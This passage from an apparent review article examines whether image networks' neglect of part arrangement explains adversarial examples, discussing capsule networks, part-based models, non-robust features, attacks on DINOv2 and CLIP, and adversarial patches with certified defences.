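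The capsules' apparent advantage may come from errors in the attack's calculation. The attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel back through every round of routing, and Gu and colleagues suspected that this gave unreliable directions for changing the pixels. They skipped the routing, took the plain average of the parts' predictions and attacked that instead. The capsule network's accuracy fell to 4.8%. On photographs of house numbers, its accuracy was 34.8% under the ordinary attack and 8.1% under the new one.

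Training on adversarial examples removed most of the remaining difference. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet then withstood 43.9% of attacks and the capsule network withstood 43.7%, or 44.1% if its training included the new attack. The ResNet did somewhat better on unaltered images.

CapsNet also learns to reconstruct the input from the winning capsule, and a poor reconstruction can reveal an adversarial example. On small pictures of clothing, however, an attack designed to fool both the classifier and this check succeeded 86.1% of the time.

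### Why the comparisons disagree

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, favour capsules. They compared DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, with a CNN of the same depth that had ordinary layers in place of the capsules. The CNN was about as accurate as DeepCaps on unaltered images but much less accurate on distorted ones, and PGD attacks reduced its accuracy more on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. DeepCaps had mixed results against ResNet-20, a well-established CNN.

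| Test | DeepCaps | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted digits | 87.6% | 96.4% |
| Distorted traffic signs | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| Distorted CIFAR-10 images | 78.7% | 75.8% |
| Attacked digits (limit 5% of brightness range) | 1.2% | 86.8% |
| Attacked traffic signs (limit 2%) | 50.4% | 19.0% |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 images (limit 0.5%) | 37.5% | 1.4% |

The choice of CNN explains much of the disagreement about distortion. The CNN of the same depth ends in a fully connected layer, like the weak CNN of 2017. ResNet-20 uses average pooling and beats the capsules on distorted digits, as the pooling CNN did in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*. Even when two networks match in size or depth, the comparison is unfair if only one has the component that improves performance on the test.

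For adversarial examples, the strength and type of attack matter more. On CIFAR-10, *RobCaps* limited changes to the image to about a sixth of the size allowed in the vote-attack experiments, and its attacks went through the routing. A different attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a network, succeeded against every network on every CIFAR-10 image. But it needed changes nearly three times as large for DeepCaps as for ResNet-20, so capsules may have some real advantage on that dataset.

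The two sides agree about routing. When Marchisio and colleagues replaced three rounds of routing with one, DeepCaps did slightly better on all three sets of distorted images, and the smallest-change attack fooled it on 74.0% of digits instead of 86.8%. Under PGD, the three-round version did slightly better on digits and CIFAR-10, but an unreliable attack calculation would produce the same result.

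### Why capsules stayed small

The number of weights in the original design grows quickly with image size and the number of categories. CapsNet has 1,152 part capsules and ten digit capsules, and each pair has its own 8-by-16 matrix, for a total of about 1.5 million weights. Applied unchanged to 224-pixel photographs with 1,000 categories, it would have 346,112 part capsules and about 44 billion weights in those matrices alone. Later designs avoid this by sharing matrices or shrinking the feature maps first. The matrix capsule network for smallNORB needed only 310,000 parameters. But routing is still slow, because the network repeats it for every image.

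Matrix capsules were also less accurate on photographs, with an error rate of 11.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 8% for the ResNet-18 in the vote-attack experiments. Capsule networks matched that ResNet-18 only when they used another ResNet-18 to extract the parts.

Levi and van der Wilk (2025), in *SynDaCaTE*, found a likely reason. They generated images of characters made of lines, so that they knew the exact pose of every part. With few training images, CapsNet named the characters much less accurately than a small modern CNN. They then trained a separate CNN to report the poses of the lines, and gave its internal responses to both networks in place of the images. Both networks improved and performed about equally well. CapsNet's main weakness was therefore in finding the parts, which its designers had left to two ordinary convolutional layers. Capsules are meant to assemble parts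 into objects, but even with the parts supplied, CapsNet did this no better than the small CNN.

Levi and van der Wilk gave several networks the exact poses of the parts of characters, in random order, and had them predict the whole characters. With at least two layers of attention, a transformer had less than a tenth of the error of the other networks, which did not include CapsNet. The networks still had information about how the parts were arranged, because each part came with its position. This result is consistent with the high scores of some transformers on visual anagrams, and it suggests that attention now does what Hinton intended routing to do.

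Levi and van der Wilk write that the field has largely forgotten capsules in favour of convolution and attention, but some research continues. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the routing procedure converges, and lists uses such as medical image segmentation and human pose estimation. New designs include *MSPCaps* (2025), which works at several scales, and *EquiCaps* (2025), a pre-trained capsule network meant to retain pose. This work has not brought capsules back into general use in image recognition.

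### Naming the parts first

Another approach is to train the network with labeled parts. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with ROCK, introduced in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022). ROCK's first stage is a modified ResNet-50 that labels each cell of a 28-by-28 grid as a particular part, such as "bird head" or "cat leg", or as background. It was trained on images in which people had outlined the parts by hand.

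The second stage learns very little. For each category, it keeps the largest connected region of each part and checks which parts touch. Hand-written rules state which ones should, for example that a bird's head joins its torso. The score of category c is

S_c = (sum of N_r × P_r over the rules that hold) / (sum of N_r over all its rules)

where N_r is how often the link in rule r occurs in the training images, and P_r is the network's confidence in the two parts, added up over the cells they cover. Suppose the head–torso link occurs 900 times in training and the torso–wing link 300 times, and their confidences in a new image are 40 and 20. The score for "bird" is (900 × 40 + 300 × 20) / 1,200 = 35. If the head is detached from the torso, only the second rule holds and the score falls to 5.

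ROCK therefore uses only one aspect of arrangement, which is whether parts touch. A bird with its head attached to the wrong end of its torso would still satisfy its rules. A face with its mouth and one eye swapped might too, if the rules only required each feature to touch the skin around it.

The researchers compared ROCK with an ordinary ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The table gives the limits in steps of the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

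| Task | Limit | ResNet-50 | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces or bodies | 1 | 72.3% | 87.4% |
| Faces or bodies | 2 | 12.0% | 43.3% |
| 10 categories | 1 | 2.9% | 23.3% |
| 10 categories | 2 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| 125 categories | 0.5 | 19.3% | 28.7% |
| 125 categories | 1 | 3.5% | 9.2% |

ROCK's robustness did not make it less accurate than the ResNet-50 on unaltered images. It is still very vulnerable, since a change of two brightness steps makes it misclassify most images in the ten-category task.

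To see where the gain came from, Li and colleagues removed one component at a time and attacked the ten-category networks with PGD at a limit of 1. The segmentation network's architecture, trained in the ordinary way to name the object, scored 5.4%. Labelling every cell with the object's name raised this to 14.4%, labelling cells with parts raised it to 19.4%, and adding the full set of rules raised it to 28.2%. So more than a third of the improvement came from training the network to label every cell, without any information about parts or their links.

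The contribution of the rules is the hardest to trust. A rule either holds or fails, so an attacker can't calculate how a slight change in a pixel would affect it. The researchers designed five attacks to overcome this problem and reported the most damaging. They also tried attacks that need only the network's outputs. But two of them later warned, in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), that using rules this way could make ROCK seem more robust than it is.

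The network in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem. It also segments parts first, but a tiny neural network then classifies the object, so an attacker can trace the effect of every pixel. In one version, the tiny network receives only five numbers for each part: a confidence score, the two coordinates of the part's centre, and its spread in height and width. This version is close to the original capsule idea, without the routing.

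They trained the part-based network and a ResNet-50 on adversarial examples to recognise 11 broad categories, and attacked both with AutoAttack at a limit of 8. One training method trades accuracy on unaltered images against robustness, and they used it to match the two networks at about 91% on those images. The part-based network then scored 24.1% under attack and the ResNet 7.7%. With another method, the two were almost equally robust (39.2% and 37.7%), but the part-based network scored 86.5% on unaltered images and the ResNet 74.7%.

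A network can therefore base its whole decision on parts and be less fragile than one that can use anything in the image. This counts against the idea that relying on parts by itself makes CNNs easy to fool. It doesn't show that representing the positions of parts makes networks more robust, because the part-based networks were also trained with much more detailed labels. Successful attacks usually changed the labels the network gave to parts but left their shapes intact, so the network might outline a head well but label it as another animal's. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the shapes are harder to manipulate.

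The advantage shrinks on larger tasks. For PartImageNet++, Li and colleagues had people outline the parts in 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and used a trained network to label the rest. After adversarial training, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 38.1% under AutoAttack at a limit of 4. A network that segmented parts and then classified them scored 38.7%, with more than twice as many parameters. The best result, 39.1%, came from a ResNet-50 trained with extra layers that outlined parts. These layers were removed after training, so the network no longer represented parts explicitly at test time.

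## Whether ignoring arrangement explains adversarial examples

Most of the evidence is against the idea that tiny perturbations fool convolutional networks because the networks ignore how parts are arranged. Some networks use arrangement well and are still very easy to fool, and others resist small perturbations without getting any better at using arrangement. A network supposedly gives the same answer after a face is rearranged, which is a large change, but a different answer after a tiny adversarial perturbation. Although these errors are opposite, both can come from relying on a few predictive local features.

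### Too invariant or too sensitive

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines both errors by comparing the network with an "oracle", which in practice is a person. D(x) is the label the network gives an image x, and o(x) is the label a person gives it. Somebody changes x, which the network had labelled correctly, into x*.

- The network is too sensitive if D(x*) ≠ D(x) although o(x*) = o(x).
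- The network is too invariant if D(x*) = D(x) although o(x*) ≠ o(x).

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, add a limit on the size of the change, ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. The size is often the largest change to any single pixel, but it can also be the number of changed pixels or a measure of the total change. For an invariance error, they also require that a person can still put x* in one of the categories.

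By these definitions, a rearranged face is an invariance error only if the rearrangement changes the correct answer to another available one, such as "not a face". Visual anagrams meet this condition, since the pieces of a wolf image are rearranged to form an elephant, but this changes the image far more than the usual limits allow.

If the change to an image can be any size, a single image can count as both errors. Suppose a person sees an elephant in a picture and the network answers "wolf". If the starting image was an ordinary elephant picture, the network's answer changed when it should have stayed the same. If it was an ordinary wolf picture, the answer should have changed but didn't. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the two errors differ only in the starting image. Ordinary adversarial examples are special because the change is so small, and an explanation has to account for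 that.

### Different pictures with identical scores

To find out how much of an image the category scores leave out, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It converts the numbers that make up an image into a list of the same length, from which it can recover the image exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 numbers in the list serve as the category scores, and the rest don't affect the label. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a network like this would ignore more than 99% of its list when choosing a label.

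Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one photograph with the network's remaining outputs from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked much like the second photograph, but all 1,000 of its class scores exactly matched those of the first. The network was reasonably accurate, with a top-1 error of 29.5% on ImageNet, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50. They found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152 by searching for images whose scores nearly matched.

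Overlooking a misplaced mouth is a milder failure than giving these images the same scores. But any network that reduces the many numbers in an image to 1,000 scores must give some different images the same scores, and these were built to have matching scores. Surprisingly, they include recognizable pictures of other things.

Jacobsen and colleagues put much of the blame on cross-entropy, the standard training objective. It rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature that bears on it. This is much like the earlier argument that once fur alone identifies a tiger, training stops pushing the network to learn other features. To test their explanation, they trained networks on handwritten digits with an extra clue. In one version, the position of a single pixel near the left edge revealed the digit. In another, each digit had its own background texture. The test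 images lacked the pixel or had randomly chosen textures.

| Network and training objective | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, standard | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, standard | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, revised | 34.7% | 60.0% |

With the clue present, every network had an error rate below 1%, compared with 90% for guessing. The revised objective trains a second classifier to read the digit from the numbers the network doesn't use for its scores, and penalizes the network when that classifier succeeds. This pushes information about the digit into the scores. It helped a good deal, but the error rate without the clue was still 34.7%, which is very high for handwritten digits.

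The single pixel is the clearest example of one cause producing both errors. A ResNet that relies on the pixel is too sensitive, because deleting the pixel hardly changes the picture but usually makes the answer wrong. It should also be too invariant, because its answer should stay the same if the digit changes and the pixel doesn't. Jacobsen and colleagues call this reliance on a few highly predictive features "narrow learning".

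### Curing one error can worsen the other

Tramèr and colleagues found that, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, making a network less sensitive made it more invariant, which suggests that the two errors do not always have the same cause.

Suppose a network keeps its answer for every change to an image up to some size limit. If the limit is larger than the smallest change that makes a person see a different category, the network must be wrong about the image whose category changed. If the limit is smaller, larger changes that don't alter the category may still fool the network. Choosing the limit well would solve this only if the measure of size matched human perception, and the usual measures don't. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and by a standard measure of total change this was no larger than adding noise that people can't see.

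To change a digit as little as possible, the researchers found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and copied over parts of the difference. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people then labelled the altered digits. When each pixel could change by up to 40% of the brightness range, this automatic method changed people's answers for 37 of 100 images. One researcher also altered images by hand within the same limit, and people's answers changed for 88% of them.

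The networks that resisted ordinary attacks did worst on these images. At a limit of 30%, an undefended ResNet-18 matched people's new labels for 33% of the digits that had really changed, while a network trained on adversarial examples up to that limit matched none. These results come from few digits, since only 21 of the 100 automatic attempts at this limit succeeded. The vulnerability also grew with the strength of the adversarial training.

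A mathematical proof showed that another network would keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change within the 40% limit. On the 100 automatically altered images, this network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even when changing the image makes a different answer right.

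Adding small shifts and rotations during training brought the robust networks closer to people, but the networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

This trade-off probably matters little directly for a rearranged face. Swapping a mouth and an eye changes many pixels by far more than the limit in adversarial training on photographs, often 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, so such training doesn't require a network to ignore the swap. Tramèr and colleagues say the trade-off isn't yet apparent on ImageNet, where no network resists large enough perturbations. But the results on digits show that a network can become much harder to fool with small changes and also more likely to miss a change that matters.

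### Features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best argument for a common cause. It proposes that networks learn any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see, and that adversarial perturbations work by changing those patterns.

Suppose there are two categories, dogs with y = +1 and cats with y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

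average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the most damaging perturbation δ within the allowed limit:

average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a feature averages +0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cats, and a perturbation can push it 0.5 in the wrong direction. The average of y × f(x), where y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, then drops from 0.3 to −0.2. The feature is useful but non-robust, because the perturbation makes it indicate the wrong animal on average. If another feature starts at 0.8 and a perturbation can move it by only 0.1, it is robust. Ordinary training favors the second feature here only because it predicts better.

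To show that non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network gave it a different label, then treated that label as correct. An image labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on normal photographs with the right labels. They chose the new labels at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other, so that, for example, every dog was labelled "cat".

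| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harsher test, because a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would label every real dog a cat. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

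Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on it in the ordinary way had good accuracy both on normal images and under attack. So how easy a network is to fool depends on the training images as well as the training method.

Not all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who made some with no useful features, so a network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to normal images. They also cite Goh, who found that a little of the accuracy with random labels could come from robust features that leaked in. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples arise because networks store more features than they have units, which makes the features interfere with one another.

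Still, non-robust features make it plausible that ignoring arrangement is linked to adversarial examples. If the fine texture of an animal's fur predicts its label, training puts little pressure on a network to learn where the ears belong, and a perturbation that alters the texture can change the network's answer. Narrow reliance on fur would then explain both the failure to notice rearranged features and the vulnerability to perturbations, as reliance on the single pixel did.

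However, the definition of a non-robust feature doesn't require it to be local. The exact distance between two faint edges is a relation, and a small perturbation might well destroy it. Some local features are also robust, such as a big dark pupil on a white eye, which a small perturbation can't hide.

### How far a tiny change can shift an average

This can be worked out for a network that certainly ignores arrangement. Take one that averages the scores of N patches, as a BagNet does. For each patch, let s be the score of the correct category minus the score of its closest rival. The network is right as long as the average is above zero:

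S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

An attacker may now change each pixel value by at most ε. Write δₖ for the change to pixel value k, and gₖ for the gradient, the rate at which S rises as that pixel value rises. For small changes,

change in S ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

The attacker does the most damage by lowering every pixel value with a positive gradient by ε and raising every one with a negative gradient by ε. Every term then counts against the correct answer:

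largest fall in S ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

Suppose the patches don't overlap, each contains n pixel values, and each patch's own score changes at a rate of a (up or down) with every one of them. The average divides this rate by N, so |gₖ| = a/N. There are N × n pixel values in all, which gives

largest fall in S ≈ ε × N × n × a/N = ε × n × a

The number of patches cancels out. Averaging over more of them gives no protection, because the attacker can change them all at once.

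A color patch 33 pixels wide has 33 × 33 × 3 = 3,267 values. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, let a be 0.1 and ε be 2/255, a change of two brightness steps. The fall is then 0.0078 × 3,267 × 0.1 ≈ 2.6, enough to overturn a lead of 2. If a is 0.01 instead, the fall is only about 0.26 and the network is still right. Both versions are equally blind to arrangement. What separates them is the size of their gradients. (In a real BagNet the patches overlap, and the gradients from different patches can partly cancel at a shared pixel, but the formula with |gₖ| still holds.)

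Random noise of the same size does far less. If each pixel value goes up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in S is

ε × a × √(n/N)

With 36 patches and a = 0.1, the effect of the noise is about 0.0075, less than 1/300 of the attack's effect. Noise can therefore barely affect a network's output even when the network is easily fooled by an attack that changes each pixel by no more than the noise does.

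A network that represents how features are arranged can still be fooled by small pixel changes. The "eye above mouth" filter from the earlier toy face computed max(0, eye + mouth − 1), which is 1 for an intact face. Suppose the eye detector takes 400 pixel values as input, and its response has a gradient of 0.16 with respect to each. Changing each value by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the response reduces it by 400 × 0.16 × 2/255 ≈ 0.5. If the mouth detector's response also falls by 0.5, the filter outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so it no longer detects the arrangement, even though the eye is still above the mouth.

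An attacker can also make the filter respond as if the features were correctly arranged. The filter outputs 0 for the rearranged face, but raising the mouth response from 0 to 0.5 raises the output to 0.5.

A relation detector can only be as reliable as the part detectors that feed it. It might seem that an attacker would find it harder to fool several parts consistently, but a per-pixel limit lets the attacker change every part at no extra cost. (Relations could help more against an adversarial patch, which leaves the rest of the picture alone.)

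Adversarial examples can occur even when the inputs aren't images and have no spatial arrangement for a classifier to ignore. Tramèr and colleagues analyse an artificial task in which each input is a list of d + 2 numbers. One number determines the true category, another usually agrees with it, and the other d each average 1/√d in one category and −1/√d in the other. With d = 10,000, those averages are 0.01 and −0.01, so shifting each number by 0.02 is enough to swap them. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a classifier trained for the highest accuracy on cleaned-up data from this task is vulnerable to changes of order 1/√d.

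### Training against attacks does not teach arrangement

These calculations show that a network can have adversarial examples without ignoring arrangement, but ignoring arrangement could still make real networks more fragile. Researchers could check this by making networks more robust and testing whether they become more sensitive to arrangement.

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool by training it on attacked images with their correct labels. In the CNNs that Doshi and colleagues tested, stronger attacks during training raised shape bias but barely raised the Configural Shape Score (CSS). If the same cause made CNNs fragile and made them ignore arrangement, the CSS should have risen too.

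This test could miss a small improvement in the use of arrangement, because adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on normal images, and that general loss of accuracy could hide the improvement. It is less likely to hide a large one.

A plausible reason for the rise in shape bias is that a strong outline is difficult to erase with a small perturbation, while a faint surface pattern is easy to alter. A network that has learned to avoid fragile features could come to rely on separate pieces of outline, which is enough to raise its shape bias.

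Conversely, increasing shape bias doesn't look like a promising way to make networks robust either. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) compared 76 networks, including vision transformers and large CNNs with relatively strong shape bias. Most of the networks without adversarial training had poor accuracy under attack.

The researchers mainly studied spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. Low frequencies carry broad regions of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The researchers added noise to one band of frequencies at a time and measured how much was needed to reduce accuracy to 50%. The fourteen people tested relied on a band one octave wide, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which makes each cycle 4 to 8 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. The networks' bands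 were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise that people could ignore still disrupted the networks.

Among the adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had wider bands. If relying on the wrong frequencies made networks easy to fool, they should have had narrower bands, more like those of humans. The band's width, center and peak sensitivity to noise together accounted for 66% of the variation in these networks' accuracy under attack. But the networks were all versions of one ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, so anything that changed steadily with the training would correlate with robustness. Across all 76 networks, the width of the band didn't predict robustness.

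Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) show in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* how misleading such correlations can be. They started with CNNs trained to name objects and to make one of their last layers respond like part of the human visual cortex. These brain-guided networks were harder to fool, and their robustness correlated with how much they relied on the human frequency band (0.98) and on very low frequencies (0.87).

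The researchers then trained new networks to rely on those bands directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left the chosen band intact and scrambled the phases of the other frequencies, which puts their detail in the wrong places. Favoring the human band shifted the networks towards it but made them easier to fool, and a stronger shift made them even easier to fool. Favoring low frequencies helped a little at best, even though it shifted the networks much further than brain guidance had. Favoring both bands also left the networks easier to fool than those with ordinary training.

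The low-frequency result is the closest of these to a test of arrangement. In one condition, only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image stayed intact, which means waves at least 64 pixels long on a 224-pixel image. Not much survives at that scale except the coarse layout of the picture. Rewarding networks for using it bought very little robustness. (Coarse layout isn't the same as the arrangement of recognizable parts, though, and no eye or mouth would be recognizable in such an image.)

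### Networks that use arrangement are still easy to fool

Models with higher CSS seem to be more robust. Across the 86 models, Doshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between CSS and accuracy on noisy images, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. The images came from ten categories and had five types of noise at several levels of severity. CSS also predicted how much a model relies on the object rather than the background (0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias).

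But this noise is random, so its effects on a score mostly cancel. Doshi and colleagues did not report a correlation between CSS and accuracy under attack. They also compared existing models, and those with high CSS tend to have much larger training sets, which could improve accuracy on noisy images whether or not the models use arrangement.

DINOv2, the family of transformers trained without labels, shows that a model can handle ordinary image changes well and still fail under adversarial attack. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that a small DINOv2 copes very well with blur, JPEG compression and the loss of color, but that a standard PGD attack severely damages its performance. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same small model on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. The model scored 94.9% on normal images, 94.6% after JPEG compression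 and 94.4% in greyscale, but 0.0% after a PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most three brightness steps.

The larger models resist attacks no better. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, attacked four sizes of DINOv2 on ImageNet, including the base size, which classifies 61% of anagram pairs correctly. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, did the same to CLIP. The attack limits in the table are in steps of the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

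| Model | Test | Limit | Normal images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | Pascal VOC | 3 | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, small | ImageNet | 8 | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, base | ImageNet | 8 | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, large | ImageNet | 8 | 85.5% | 0.3% |
| DINOv2, giant | ImageNet | 8 | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 2 | 61.9% | 0.3% |

If networks were easy to fool mainly because they ignore arrangement, DINOv2-base should hold up better than it does. The comparison is imperfect because an attack that reduces nearly every undefended network's accuracy to zero can't reveal small differences between them. A weaker attack might show that DINOv2 has some advantage over a ResNet-50, but it could hardly show that using arrangement solves the problem.

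The adversarial perturbations don't seem to destroy what DINOv2 needs to recognize the object. When Belousov and colleagues blurred the attacked Pascal VOC images before giving them to the model, its accuracy rose from 0.0% to 88.6%, close to the 90.8% it scored on blurred normal images. The attack must have left the parts and their arrangement intact and changed only fine detail that the blur removed. Blurring isn't a reliable defense, however, because a different attack, designed to survive changes to the image, lowered accuracy on the blurred images to 69.7%.

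SigLIP, whose base model names 78% of anagram pairs correctly, is harder to judge because Belousov and colleagues attacked it as part of PaliGemma. PaliGemma passes SigLIP's output to a language model and answers questions about images. On questions that can't be answered with yes, no or a number, its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 51.8% under PGD and to 32.7% under their strongest attack, again with a limit of three steps.

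These results show that SigLIP is vulnerable, but not whether it is any less vulnerable than DINOv2. The attack had a different target from the one on DINOv2. It tried to make SigLIP's output as different as possible from the original, without aiming at a wrong answer to any particular question. The language model can also answer some questions, such as the color of a banana, mostly from general knowledge. PaliGemma also uses a larger version of SigLIP than the one that scored 78%.

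Models like these can become more robust without changing architecture. Cui and colleagues trained CLIP's image network further on adversarial examples, while keeping it close to what the original model had learned about images and captions. On ImageNet, the network's accuracy under the two-step attack rose from 0.3% to 41.5%. Across 16 datasets, it rose from 0.4% to 35.1%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 65.6% to 59.6%. Capsule networks and ROCK, which explicitly build parts into the network, had remained vulnerable to similar attacks.

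*Backbone is All You Need* (2026), however, reports that attacks on a DINOv2-based detector of AI-generated images never succeeded more than 62% of the time, and attributes this resistance to the stability of DINOv2's features. Pulfer and colleagues' measurements make that explanation hard to accept. When they attacked DINOv2-base's features directly, without aiming at any label, the cosine similarity between the features of the original and altered images fell to 0.05. The features were nearly unrelated, even though the two images would look almost the same to a person.

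## Attacks confined to one region of the image

An adversarial patch changes only one region of an image, but the attacker can put anything there, including a pattern printed on a sticker. Of all attacks, patches are the most directly tied to recognition by parts. If a network adds up evidence from different places, very strong false evidence from the patch can outweigh all the true evidence, wherever the patch is in the image.

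Suppose a network averages its scores over 49 positions, as a ResNet-50 does for a 224-pixel image, and the correct category leads its closest rival by 2 at every position. If an attacker controls four positions, the other 45 still give the correct category a combined lead of 90. The attack succeeds if the rival leads by more than 22.5 at each of the four, and an ordinary average does not limit how large a score can be. The attacker can use any four positions, because the average does not depend on their order.

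*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ResNet-50 got 99.9% of its ImageNet answers wrong when attacked with patches covering 3% of each image. The patches tended to produce extremely large scores for the wrong category. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect for patches designed to work on any image, which usually cause popular CNNs to produce feature vectors with very large norms.

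Adding up evidence is only part of the explanation. A patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of positions in the ResNet-50 that favoured a wrong category from 59.9% to 84.4%, so it changed far more than 3% of the positions. It could do so because the network's receptive fields are 483 pixels wide. This width lets the network relate distant parts of the image, but it also lets a single patch affect most units.

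### Pasting one photograph into another

A photograph of an ordinary object can also work as a patch. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to design patches that made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies, and noticed that the patches contained coloured circles. They then pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's classification changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

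This example is weak evidence of how often such pasting works, because the paper shows only the six images, out of 50, in which pasting raised the target's score most, and gives no overall success rate. It also reports that pasting shrunken photographs of a target category into arbitrary images gave that category an average confidence of only 0.24%, so a random pasted object usually doesn't make the network choose its category.

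*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated the search and measured its success. The program searched 265,457 natural images for the ones with embeddings most like those of artificial patches. It excluded any image for which the target class was already among the network's top ten labels. For each pair of classes, it kept the ten images that most raised the target's score when pasted in random places.

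They paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories with the five that the network most often confused it with. They also tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines. A pasted picture's success rate is the share of images that get the target label after pasting, minus the share that got it before.

| Pasted pictures | Share with a success rate of at least 50% |
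|---|---|
| Similar categories, pictures found by the search | 6.9% of 50,000 |
| Similar categories, pieces cut from photographs of the target | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic objects, pictures found by the search | 0.1% of 1,000 |

Most of the pictures failed even after this selection, although for all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs at least one picture fooled the network on at least one image. Pieces of the target itself worked better than the pictures from the search, but they are weaker evidence of a mistake, because a photocopier with part of a printer pasted over it could arguably be labeled as either. Successful attacks with unrelated pictures are more informative. For example, pasting in a cat made the network label envelopes as cartons and photocopiers as printers.

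We would expect a gap between similar and dissimilar categories if the network adds up evidence, because a picture of a bee already gives "fly" a fairly high score and the pasted object needs to add less. The random placement of the object also fits this explanation, although the experiment did not compare locations. The experiment doesn't show that the network ignores how a bee's own parts are arranged, because the pasting left most of them in place.

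### When a patch provably cannot win

The same arithmetic can protect a network if each local score has a limit. Suppose every category receives n local scores between 0 and 1, the network averages them, and a patch can reach at most k of them. At worst, the patch lowers k of the correct category's scores from 1 to 0 and raises k of a rival's from 0 to 1. Each average then moves by k/n, so no patch of that size can change the label if

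correct average − rival average > 2k/n

for every rival. With 100 scores, 9 of them within reach, and averages of 0.60 and 0.35, the lead is 0.25 and 2k/n is 0.18. The worst possible patch changes the averages to 0.51 and 0.44, and the correct category still wins. This certificate, as researchers call such a proof, covers every pattern and location, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the patch could reach 16 scores, 2k/n would be 0.32 and the proof would fail, although a successful attack might still not exist.

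The value of k depends on the receptive field. *PatchGuard* gives the number of positions within reach along each side of the feature map as

(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

where p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the receptive field and s is the distance between neighbouring receptive fields, all in pixels. BagNet-17, with its 17-pixel receptive fields, has 26 × 26 = 676 positions spaced 8 pixels apart. An adversarial patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of the image and reaches (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 positions along each side, or 36 in all. The correct category then needs a lead of only about 0.11. For a ResNet-50 the formula gives 17 positions along each side, but the map has only 7, so the patch reaches everything and the certificate is useless. In this respect, a network that cannot relate distant parts is easier to protect.

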